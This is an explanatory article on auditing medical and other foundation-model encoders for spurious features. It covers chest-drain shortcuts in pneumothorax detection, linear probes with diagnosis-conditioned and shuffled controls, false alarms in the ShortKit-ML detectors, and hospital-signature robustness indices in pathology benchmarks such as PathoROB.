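# Auditing foundation models for spurious features before downstream deployment

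## What spurious features are and why shared models spread them

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that one developer trains on a broad collection of data and others reuse for many tasks, with or without further training. For instance, one model of chest X-rays can be the basis for both a product that looks for pneumonia and another that looks for collapsed lungs. Like any model trained on examples, a foundation model can learn spurious features, which are signals that accompany the right answer in its data but have no dependable connection with it. An audit is an attempt to find these features in the shared model and learn whether anything built on it depends on them, ideally before a product reaches its users. Most of the measured evidence comes from medical imaging, where product approval is a formal step.

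### A drain that predicts a collapsed lung

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube passed through the chest wall to let the air out. Drains are easy to see on an X-ray. Hospitals keep X-raying patients after treatment, so many of the images labeled "pneumothorax" show a lung that doctors have already treated.

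Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured this effect in a neural network trained on a public archive of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found that 80% of the pneumothoraces had one. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on the cases with drains and 0.77 on the cases without them. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random image with the condition above a random image without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The gap is consistent with the network relying on the drain but doesn't quite prove it, since treated and untreated pneumothoraces may also differ in how visible they are. The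 gap is bad for patients because the network does worse on untreated pneumothoraces, which can kill, than on those that have already been diagnosed.

In this case, the outline of the collapsed lung is a core feature because it bears on the task for a reason that holds wherever anyone uses the product. The drain is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the archive but not in an emergency department where nobody has yet treated the patient. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. The conflict group is the set of cases where the spurious feature points to the wrong label, which here means a collapsed lung with no drain or a drain in a patient whose lung is not collapsed.

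Conflict groups are hard to check because archives seldom record who belongs to them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still uses the drain as a test case, but one of its two archives, CheXpert, has no drain labels. The researchers had to train a second network to predict which images contained a drain, and they discarded every image for which the prediction was uncertain.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a task as a mapping from input features to a target, with a subset of those features relevant to solving it as intended. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that subset is spurious, so even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Some of these correlations exist in the world (waterbirds do tend to appear in front of water), while others come from how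 the data was collected, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to predict ten findings from X-rays, including pneumothorax and "support devices", meaning tubes and lines. A chest drain, which is used to treat pneumothorax, is a spurious feature for the first label but a relevant one for the second.

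Some authors call the result of a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that the horse was responding to its questioners' involuntary movements. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list distributionally robust optimization, invariant risk minimization, shortcut learning, simplicity bias and Clever Hans as names under which separate communities pursue the same goal, mostly citing their own members. The names refer to different parts of the problem. Distributionally robust optimization trains a model to minimize the worst-case loss, for example the loss on the worst-served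 group, instead of the average loss. Invariant risk minimization tries to keep only features that stay stable across several environments, such as hospitals. Simplicity bias is a proposed cause, the tendency of networks to settle on an easy feature when several would work. "Confounder" is also a common word for the spurious feature itself, although in causal analysis it strictly means a common cause of two things. Delzer and Bender mainly compare correction methods for image classifiers experimentally, so their list is more useful as a guide to search terms than as a survey.

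### Why an ordinary test rewards a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the usual historical reference, defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars are at the top right or bottom left and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. Shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and position would each separate these images equally well. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape.

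The training data gave no reason to favour shape, and the first test could not have exposed the choice. Developers commonly make a test set by splitting one collection at random, which copies every association in the collection into both parts. In the pneumothorax test set, a rule based only on the presence of a drain would find 80% of the collapsed lungs. It would find about 80% in any other random sample from the same archive, but none among patients who arrive untreated. The test would not reward a model for using only the lungs, and such a model might well score lower.

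The same bias affects how developers choose training settings before the final test. They compare settings by performance on a validation set, and in Delzer and Bender's experiments that set had too few conflict cases for the choice to be reliable.

Collecting more data does little to fix this. Geirhos and colleagues argued that shortcut opportunities survive even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because the new data contains the same associations. If every contributing hospital X-rays its patients after inserting the drain, a hundred times as many X-rays will still show the drain alongside the condition it treats. This matters for foundation models because their main appeal is the breadth of their training data.

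*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) showed that networks can get good test scores on chest X-rays even when the lungs are hidden. The researchers blacked out a box around the lungs in both the training and the test images of a chest X-ray archive. Networks trained on what was left still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, against 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the camera view. For all five conditions in the study, networks trained on whole images did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. Some of this performance is legitimate, since fluid around the lung can show up outside the masked area, but the pneumonia results are harder to explain this way. Not every model performed well on masked images. When the researchers masked the relevant structure in eye photographs, AUCs for glaucoma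 were 0.58 and 0.44, close to guessing. These were conventional networks, not foundation models, but an ordinary test set would fail to reveal the problem in either.

### How a product sits on a shared model

The part of a foundation model that matters here is the encoder, which turns an input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. In Sourget and colleagues' network the list has 1,024 entries. To make a downstream model, meaning a model for one particular task, a developer adds a small prediction layer called a head. In the simplest case the head multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

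p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b)

where the h's are the embedding, the w's and b are what the head learns, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. As Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point out, it is this last layer that settles which of the available information the prediction uses.

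A developer can freeze the encoder and train only the head, which takes little compute and few labelled examples, or fine-tune the encoder as well. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the product no longer contains the version examined beforehand, and a spurious feature in it may have become stronger or weaker.

With a frozen encoder, the head can only use what the embedding contains. If the embedding makes drains easy to read off but represents the edge of a collapsed lung faintly, a head trained on the archive will reduce its errors fastest by weighting the drain. Developers at ten companies who train heads on similar archives will tend to get the same result. Changing the design of the head may not help. *SpurAudio* (2026) combined two encoders with four kinds of head to test sound classifiers whose training data tied each class to a background noise. When the background changed, accuracy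 dropped with every head. The drop was about 10 points at the final embedding, and a smaller drop was already present at the first layer of the network. The encoders were small and the task was learning from a handful of examples, so the result is only suggestive for foundation models.

### Encoded, used, harmful

An auditor who finds a drain, a hospital or a patient's sex in an embedding has shown that the feature is encoded, which is easy to confuse with showing that it is used or harmful. A feature is encoded if somebody can read it from the embedding, usually by training a small classifier called a probe. It is used if the downstream model's output depends on it, and harmful if that dependence causes errors when people use the product.

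Kim and colleagues found a feature that is encoded but, as far as their method can show, hardly used. They computed frozen embeddings of 230,697 chest X-rays from one Boston hospital with six encoders. Probes predicted the patient's sex from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.942, higher than for any other attribute they tried. They then subtracted from each embedding the part that sex predicts linearly and retrained the heads for ten findings. The average loss was below 0.001. Removing heart failure, which the probes predicted less well (AUC 0.774), led to a loss of 0.018. However, a nonlinear probe could still recover sex after the subtraction, with an AUC of 0.97, and an average over ten findings can hide one that behaves differently.

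For example, suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, a and b, and that disease depends on a + b while sex depends on a − b. A probe for sex will succeed, using the same two numbers as the disease head. But if a + b and a − b vary independently, the disease score carries no information about sex. Glocker and colleagues describe this arrangement and conclude that a successful probe does not reveal the disease head's weights, because the probe learns its own. *ICON decomposition* (2026) also argues against treating a probe's accuracy as a measure of importance, citing earlier experiments in which removing a property from a network's internal representation often left the predictions unchanged.

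The model that encodes a spurious feature more strongly is not always the one whose head relies on it more. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) compared two foundation models for electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The recording device was easier to identify from the first model's embeddings (AUC 0.96) than from the second's (0.90). But when the researchers reversed which device went with which diagnosis, the first model's head lost 0.023 more AUC than a control head, while the second model's head lost 0.060 more.

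Showing that a spurious feature causes harm requires separate evidence. Unequal error rates between groups of patients are not enough, because they can have other causes. Kim and colleagues found gaps between racial groups averaging 0.069 in AUC, but removing race from the embedding changed the predictions by only 0.0015. They attribute the gaps to differences in how common the findings are in each group. The evidence of harm is stronger for the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined an earlier finding that pneumothorax detectors perform differently on men and women. The difference was significant on a test set with the natural mix of drains, but not after the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes. This suggests that the drain causes much of the gap, though some difference may remain.

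### When to audit

An auditor can inspect an encoder before anyone has chosen a task. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, for example, researchers passed 127,118 X-rays through a chest X-ray foundation model and plotted the main directions of variation in the embeddings. Men and women were visibly separated, which was not the case in a network trained for disease detection on the same archive. Racial groups also differed more than in that network. This kind of inspection can show that a feature is encoded, but not whether it is used for predictions, because there is no prediction head yet.

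Once a downstream model exists, the auditor can change the feature, or its association with the label, and observe how the output changes. Mussabayeva and colleagues did this with EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, in which the choice of reference electrode alters the waveform without any change in the patient. They trained one head on data where a particular reference tended to accompany an abnormal diagnosis and a control head on data where it did not. When they reversed the association on the same held-out recordings, the first head's AUC fell by about 0.2, while the control head's did not fall. Both heads received identical embeddings from the same encoder, so the failure came from combining that encoder with the first head's training data.

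The finished product adds an alarm threshold, particular scanners, a patient population, and a clinician who may or may not act on the alarm. No one can establish harm before this stage. A pneumothorax detector that relies on chest drains might do tolerably well at monitoring patients after treatment but be dangerous in triage, even with the same weights.

### One flaw, many products

When products are built separately, a flaw in one stays in that product, and a competitor's product will often get right what the first gets wrong. This is less likely when both are built on the same foundation model. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of untreated pneumothoraces. If their misses are independent, both fail on 4% of cases, and a hospital that runs both gets at least one correct answer on the other 96%. If they share an encoder that represents these cases poorly and their misses coincide completely,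 both fail on 20%, and the second detector catches none of the cases the first misses. Real pairs would presumably fall somewhere in between. Agreement between two products is therefore weaker evidence when they share an encoder, although this conclusion comes from how the products are built rather than from a count of failures in hospitals.

Sharing an encoder also makes it appealing to audit it once. Labelling thousands of X-rays for drains takes a radiologist's time, and it makes little sense for every company to pay for that separately. A company that licenses an encoder may never see the data it was trained on, whereas the supplier can test for known problems early, and its fixes reach every product that adopts the new version. But the EEG experiment shows a limit of auditing only the encoder. Such an audit would have given the same answer for two heads, even though only one of them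 depended on the reference electrode.

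## Probing embeddings for information that should not matter

Probing an encoder for a known attribute takes little work, because it needs only stored embeddings and a record of that attribute. Researchers have used probes to find information about race, sex and camera type in models that were not trained to encode it. However, the results are easy to misread, and some automated tools produce false positives.

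### A probe audit step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chest X-ray encoder records which type of machine took the image. Hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so a model could learn to treat the look of a portable image as a sign of disease. The auditor passes a few thousand X-rays through the frozen encoder and stores each one's embedding E, attribute A (the machine type) and diagnosis Y.

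The auditor then trains a probe on some of the images to predict A from E and scores it on the rest. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear head. All of one patient's images must go on the same side of the split, or the probe can score well by recognising patients from the training images.

Next, the auditor compares the score with chance. If 80% of the images come from fixed machines, a probe that always answers "fixed" is right 80% of the time. MIT Critical Data's *Probe-based Detection*, a guide from a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, corrects for this as follows:

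corrected accuracy = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the share of the commonest group. An accuracy of 85% becomes 0.25 after this correction. However, the guide also assigns risk levels to the raw accuracy, with "low" below 55% and "very high" above 85%. These bands don't work when there are many groups. With 88 equally common camera models, guessing is right about 1% of the time, so a probe with 20% accuracy has found a lot but still counts as low risk.

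The last step is to repeat the comparison separately for each diagnosis.

### Why the diagnosis has to stay fixed

If an encoder represents pneumonia perfectly and nothing else about the X-rays in an archive, the best a probe for scanner type can do is predict "portable" when the embedding indicates pneumonia and "fixed" when it does not.

| Diagnosis | Portable | Fixed | Probe correct | Correct if always naming the commoner machine |
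|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 400 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| No pneumonia | 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| All images | 500 | 500 | 800 | 500 |

On the whole archive, the probe identifies the machine correctly 80% of the time, against a baseline of 50%, but only because it has learned that patients with pneumonia tend to get the portable machine. Within each diagnosis, the probe is still right 80% of the time, which is no better than always guessing the more common machine. If the encoder did record which machine was used, the probe could identify some of the 100 pneumonia patients who had the fixed one, and it would get more than 400 right in the first row.

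Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, a preprint about a software package for such audits, write the criterion as

I(E; A | Y) > 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the embedding reduces uncertainty about the attribute once we know the diagnosis. In the imaginary archive, the embedding carries 0.28 bits of information about the machine if we ignore the diagnosis and none once we know it. An auditor who followed the package's guide would check for any information about the group without conditioning on the diagnosis, and so would flag this harmless encoder.

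The criterion has two weaknesses. First, patients with the same diagnosis can differ in severity. If the pneumonia patients on portable machines are also sicker, the probe can beat the baseline because the encoder represents severity, even if it records nothing about the machine. Second, the test fails when the attribute and the diagnosis coincide perfectly. If every pneumonia patient had the portable machine and nobody else did, the machine would never vary within a diagnosis, and I(E; A | Y) would be zero whatever the encoder recorded. This is also when relying on the machine would most improve a head's predictions. To detect whether the encoder records the machine, the auditor would need images from a hospital that assigns its machines differently.

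It therefore helps to measure the link between the attribute and the diagnosis separately. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) presents G-AUDIT, which examines the dataset instead of the encoder. It relates the labels to properties such as age, clinical site and imaging protocol, and estimates the risk that a model will use each property as a shortcut.

### Race in X-rays and cameras in photographs

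In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021; published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author) trained networks to identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which doctors cannot easily do. On three chest X-ray archives, the networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When tested on the other two archives, each network still had AUCs of at least 0.96.

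These networks learned race directly from the images, so the images contain that information, but a diagnostic model might not retain it. A smaller experiment in the same paper used a probe to test whether one does. The researchers trained a network to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR, an archive from a Boston hospital. They then removed its last layer, froze the rest and trained a new last layer to predict race, which it did with an AUC of 0.86. The AUC was 0.83 when the original network had been trained to recognise individual patients instead.

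Differences in disease explain little of this. When the researchers predicted race from the recorded diagnoses alone, the AUC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.61. This is far below 0.86, although the comparison is not the same as repeating the probe within each diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues worry that a model could use race to make errors that radiologists would be unable to notice, because radiologists cannot see race in the image. They stress that a model's ability to predict race is not itself the problem.

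Outside medicine, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 frozen image encoders for traces of how a photograph was taken and stored. In the first experiment, they gave each training photograph a randomly chosen processing setting, such as one of six kinds of JPEG compression, and trained a linear probe to identify it. Random assignment makes the setting independent of the photograph's subject, so conditioning is unnecessary. The probes were most accurate on contrastive vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which learn by matching images to captions. With the best of these encoders, accuracy exceeded 80% for compression, sharpening and resizing, where guessing would give 17%, 33% and 33%.

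Cameras can't be randomly assigned to existing photographs, and people photograph different things with phones than with other cameras. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* therefore masked the central 90% of each image, which brought the encoders' recognition of the subject close to chance. Most of the vision-language encoders could still distinguish smartphone photographs from others more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's supplement reports higher accuracies without the mask, which suggests that an ordinary camera probe gets part of its score from the subject, like the pneumonia probe in the imaginary archive.

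Ramos and colleagues also tested whether these traces affect predictions. They classified each photograph by its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. They arranged the training photographs so that those in the correct class had different compression from the test photograph, while those in the wrong classes had the same compression. Accuracy fell, most of all for the vision-language encoders. When they assigned compression at random, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline. The same trace in the same encoder can therefore reduce accuracy a lot or very little, depending on how it is correlated with the classes.

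A similar effect appeared for cameras in a test with 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same object or scene, taken with two types of camera. Given one photograph, a model had to find the other in the pair. The success rate of a model that almost always succeeded could drop below 85% when all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query.

Training methods may explain why some encoders retain more information about image processing than others. Self-supervised encoders, which generally retained the least, learn to treat heavily altered copies of an image, with changes in colour and blurring, as the same image. Recording how someone processed the image does little to help with this task. When the researchers retrained a vision-language encoder with similar alterations, the probes for processing became much less accurate. However, some SigLIP models record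 less about compression without such training, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Thirteen detectors, three of which always fire

A probe is only one way to look for an attribute in an embedding. ShortKit-ML implements 20 detectors, and Cajas and colleagues benchmarked the 13 that need only embeddings and labels. Some examine the geometry of the embeddings, such as whether clusters line up with demographic groups. Others compare a classifier's predictions across groups, and three look at how training handles the groups that are hardest to learn. Each detector fires if its score passes a threshold, and the main result is the number that fired.

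The researchers first tested the detectors on artificial embeddings made of random noise. They planted an attribute by shifting a few dimensions between two groups, which let them control its strength. They used 12 of the 13 detectors, because the other one needs two attributes. Five flagged the attribute when the shift was 0.2 standard deviations, and eight did when it was 0.8 or more.

Three detectors gave positive results on every dataset, even when there was no attribute to find. One looks for a direction in the embedding space that separates the groups, and another looks for a small set of dimensions that is enough for a prediction. The third, demographic parity, compares how often the classifier predicts disease in each group. It is also a poor test of the criterion, since predictions will differ between groups whenever one group has more of the disease.

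Cajas and colleagues found that requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors to agree removed the false alarms but also missed the weakest planted attribute. By default, however, the package needs only two indicators for a "high" risk rating, according to MIT Critical Data's *Detection Methods Overview*. In the preprint's tests, counting indicators this way gave a false alarm on every dataset without a planted attribute.

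They then applied all 13 detectors to real X-rays, using seven encoders on CheXpert and four on MIMIC-CXR. The table shows the range across encoders, before and after removing the three detectors that always fired on noise.

| Archive and attribute | Detectors firing, of 13 | Without the three, of 10 | Encoders where the probe fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, sex | 6–8 | 3–5 | 6 of 7 |
| CheXpert, age and race | 6–7 | 3–4 | 0 of 7 |
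| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 5–6 | 2–4 | 3 of 4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age and race | 5 | 2–3 | 0 of 4 |

For age and race on MIMIC-CXR, the preprint's text gives the adjusted figure as 2 of 10. The detailed results match this for three encoders but show 3 for the fourth, MedSigLIP. For sex, the text gives the upper end of the range as 3, but the detailed results show 4.

Cajas and colleagues conclude that demographic information is consistently detectable across archives and encoders. For sex, this conclusion still holds after the adjustment, but mainly because of the probe results. The probe detected sex in nine of the 11 combinations of archive and encoder, and Kim and colleagues detected it just as readily with many more images. The count of detectors adds little to this evidence.

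The evidence for race is much weaker. The probe did not flag race on any encoder. For three of the four encoders on MIMIC-CXR, only two detectors still flag race after the adjustment: the clustering detector and the "frequency" detector, which looks for group differences concentrated in a few dimensions. But the frequency detector also flagged every noise dataset when the embeddings had 512 dimensions, and at least one of these encoders produces 768. Without the frequency detector, only the clustering detector provides evidence for race on those three encoders.

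The preprint's explanation is that the encoders represent race nonlinearly, so a linear probe cannot detect it. That is possible, but it fits poorly with the frequency detector, which MIT Critical Data says assumes that a linear probe is sufficient. Banerjee and colleagues also recovered race with a linear layer on a frozen chest X-ray network, though they used a different network and far more images. I(E; A | Y) could well be above zero for race in these encoders, and the probe may have missed it. The probe had only about 1,273 images on MIMIC-CXR, where the researchers also merged all non-White patients into one group.

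The fixed threshold could be another reason. In the artificial data, the probe never fired at the weakest planted strength because its score was too low, even though its weights identified the planted dimensions almost perfectly. Thresholds also seem to hide differences between attributes. Within every encoder, exactly the same detectors fired for age as for race, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to the thresholds and not to any similarity in how the encoders represent the two.

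They also claim that the demographic signal is not just a by-product of disease. To test this, they reran the detectors among patients with the same diagnosis, as the criterion requires. On CheXpert, the adjusted averages were 3.6 of 10 for sex and 3.3 for race, which they describe as moderate. Among the 259 CheXpert patients with no finding, only one of the 13 detectors fired for sex, and it was one of the three that always fire on noise, so the adjusted count is zero. Men's and women's chests look different on an X-ray whether or not they are ill, so the detectors probably missed a sex signal that was present.

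The adjustment is approximate because noise is a poor substitute for real embeddings. One geometric detector fired on every noise dataset with 256 or more dimensions but never on the real X-rays. Demographic parity also always fired on noise, but it did not fire for MedSigLIP on MIMIC-CXR. A better check would keep the real embeddings and shuffle the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. This would break only the link between embedding and attribute, so any remaining detection would be a false positive.

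### Can the probe learn the attribute by itself?

A more general objection is that a powerful probe can learn to work out the attribute itself instead of reading it off the embedding. An X-ray contains information about the patient's sex, and so would any embedding that preserved everything in the image. A large enough network could learn to extract sex from either. Its success on the embedding would show that the information is present, but not that the encoder has made it easy to use.

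In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. They were studying whether the language model ELMo encodes parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The assignments are meaningless, so a probe can only do well by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

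A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network could learn almost any assignment of labels to words, which its accuracy on the real task alone would not reveal. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

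Embeddings can also rank differently by selectivity than by probe accuracy. ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to identify. An auditor who ranks two encoders by probe accuracy could similarly mistake easier word identification for a better representation of the property being probed.

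In a control task for X-rays, patients are the closest equivalent of words. An auditor can give each patient a made-up label, apply it to all of that patient's images and train a probe to predict it. If a patient's images appear in both the training and the test data, the probe can score well by recognising the patient. Splitting the data by patient should bring the probe's score on the made-up labels down to chance. Ramos and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping each photographer's pictures on one side of the split.

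The same problem arises on a larger scale with hospitals. If each hospital owns only one make of scanner, a probe for scanner make may only be recognising hospitals. If the probe can learn made-up hospital labels equally well, the auditor cannot tell whether it detects scanner make or recognises hospitals without testing it on hospitals it has never seen.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probing needs a baseline but argues that control tasks are too unlike real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe whose score of 74.48% on a control task would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Control tasks assume that random labels cannot be present in the embedding. But an embedding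 that identifies the word contains everything a probe needs to look up the word's random label, so a high control score isn't always due to the probe.

Researchers still use randomised controls. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses two kinds and compares the real result with both the average and the spread of the random ones. An auditor can do this by shuffling the attribute a thousand times and counting how often a shuffled score matches or exceeds the real one.

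The choice of probe in an audit should depend on how developers will use the model. If they will train linear heads on frozen embeddings, a linear probe tests what information those heads can access. A more powerful probe is useful if they plan to train more complex heads or fine-tune the encoder.

### What a positive or negative result allows an auditor to conclude

If a linear probe beats the baseline on new patients within each diagnosis, and clearly beats the shuffled controls, the auditor can say that the encoder records the attribute, or something closely tied to it, in a form that a linear head could use. This gives the supplier a reason to warn developers to check for that attribute in their own training data. The probe result doesn't show that any head uses the attribute, as Kim and colleagues' results for sex illustrate. Testing that requires a further experiment, such as varying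 how strongly the encoder represents the attribute.

A negative result does not prove that a signal is absent, because a probe trained on 1,500 images can miss one that a developer's classifier head would find in 200,000. An auditor can measure the probe's sensitivity by adding artificial signals of known strength to the real embeddings and finding the weakest one it detects. The audit report should then state that strength along with the probe's score and its margin of error, instead of just reporting a pass.

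A negative result from a sensitive linear probe is evidence that a linear head's score can't separate portable from fixed machines among patients with the same diagnosis. The head's score is a weighted sum of the embedding, so it is one of the rules the probe could have chosen. This reasoning applies only to the attribute the auditor tested, on similar patients and with the encoder frozen. It does not cover nonlinear heads, which may find what a linear probe cannot, as Kim and colleagues' nonlinear probe did for sex.

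## Hospital signatures in pathology models

To look for cancer in a biopsy, a laboratory cuts the tissue into thin slices, mounts them on glass, stains them with dyes and, increasingly, scans them into digital images. Laboratories follow different staining protocols, and their scanners differ in optics, resolution and compression. In Camelyon, a widely used collection of lymph-node slides, the images from Utrecht are visibly more purple than those from Nijmegen. An encoder can record these differences even though they have nothing to do with disease. If one hospital supplies mostly cancers and another mostly healthy tissue, a head trained on their slides can learn to predict cancer by recognizing the hospital.

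This hospital signature is probably the best-measured spurious feature in foundation models. Archives usually record which hospital supplied a slide, but seldom record whether an X-ray shows a chest drain. Researchers can also scan one slide on several machines, or stain neighbouring slices of the same tissue in different ways, which changes the signature but leaves the tissue almost unchanged. The public PLISM dataset does this for 46 types of human tissue, with 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Many suppliers have released their pathology encoders, so researchers can run the same test on 20 of them.

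### The first robustness index

Pathology encoders usually work on patches, which are small squares cut from a slide. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) ran ten public encoders on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive. The patches covered five cancer types and five medical centres. A linear probe on one encoder, Phikon-v2, identified the centre 99% of the time and the cancer type 83%.

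To find out whether the centre or the cancer type does more to decide where an encoder places a patch, de Jong and colleagues looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space and computed a ratio:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts are totals over all patches. A value above 1 means neighbours share a cancer type more often than they share a centre. Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

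They then tested a simple classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours, and checked where the misleading neighbours came from when it was wrong. With five centres, a fifth of these neighbours should come from the patch's own centre if the centre makes no difference. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the probe result, because it links the centre to particular errors.

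### How PathoROB counts neighbours

Six months later, de Jong joined a larger group that revised the index. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark for pathology encoders, and *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. The new robustness index ignores two kinds of neighbour that the old ratio counted or could be swayed by. A neighbour with the same class and the same hospital might be close for either reason, and one that shares neither says nothing about which matters more. That leaves

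robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and OS is the number with another class from the same hospital. The index runs from 0, where the hospital accounts for every informative neighbour, to 1, where the biology does.

Suppose an auditor takes three tumour patches from one hospital and counts the ten nearest neighbours of each.

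| Patch | Same class, same hospital | Same class, other hospital (SO) | Other class, same hospital (OS) | Other class, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The old ratio is (22 + 3) / (22 + 4) = 0.96, which looks like a near tie, while the new index is 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.43. The old ratio is closer to 1 because it counts the 22 neighbours that share both properties in both the numerator and the denominator. For the same set of neighbours, the old ratio is above 1 exactly when the new index is above 0.5, so both show which side is larger, but they give different margins.

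Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) set out the remaining rules in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. The index leaves out neighbours from the patch's own slide, which would be close anyway. The number of neighbours, k, is no longer fixed at 50. The researchers find the k that best predicts the biological class for each encoder, and use the median of these values for every encoder on that dataset. The median is 11 for Camelyon and several dozen for the other datasets. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable. For example, *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used the old ratio with a k of 25.

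If an encoder placed patches at random, its index would be about 0.5 on a balanced dataset with two classes and two hospitals, because SO and OS neighbours would be equally common. With six classes and three hospitals, it would be about 0.29. An index near 0 is therefore worse than chance and means that the encoder groups patches by hospital, while an index of 0.5 can come from an encoder that has learned very little about either class or hospital. For this reason, an auditor should read the index alongside the encoder's accuracy.

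### What PathoROB found in 20 encoders

PathoROB has about 100,000 patches from 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, divided into four datasets from three public sources. Camelyon contains lymph nodes with and without breast cancer. Tolkach-ESCA contains six kinds of tissue from the oesophagus. The other two datasets come from TCGA. One crosses four cancer types with four centres, and the other consists of 94 small sets, each with two classes and two centres. In the parts used for the index, every class is equally common at every hospital, so knowing the hospital does not help predict the class.

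The benchmark's two other metrics deal with what happens when people use the embeddings. Average performance drop measures how much accuracy a head loses when its training data ties the diagnosis to the hospital. The third metric evaluates clustering, in which an algorithm groups patches without labels. On Camelyon, for instance, the clusters in Phikon-v2's embeddings match the hospitals fairly well but do not match the presence of cancer at all. The published version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), also tests whole-slide diagnosis and the retrieval of similar past cases.

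Kömen and colleagues found robustness deficits in all 20 encoders. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a separate benchmark for prostate cancer, summarises these results and reports that the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, reports that probes could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy.

These averages hide large differences between datasets. Grisi and colleagues computed the index for 20 pathology encoders. Every encoder scored above 0.6 on Tolkach-ESCA, but scores on Camelyon ranged from 0.009 to 0.842, with seven encoders below 0.11. DINOv2-B, an encoder trained on everyday photographs and included for comparison, scored 0.56 on Camelyon, higher than about half of the encoders trained on tissue images. It was somewhat less accurate than most of them at recognising tumours, so part of its advantage may come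 from capturing less detail from the slides.

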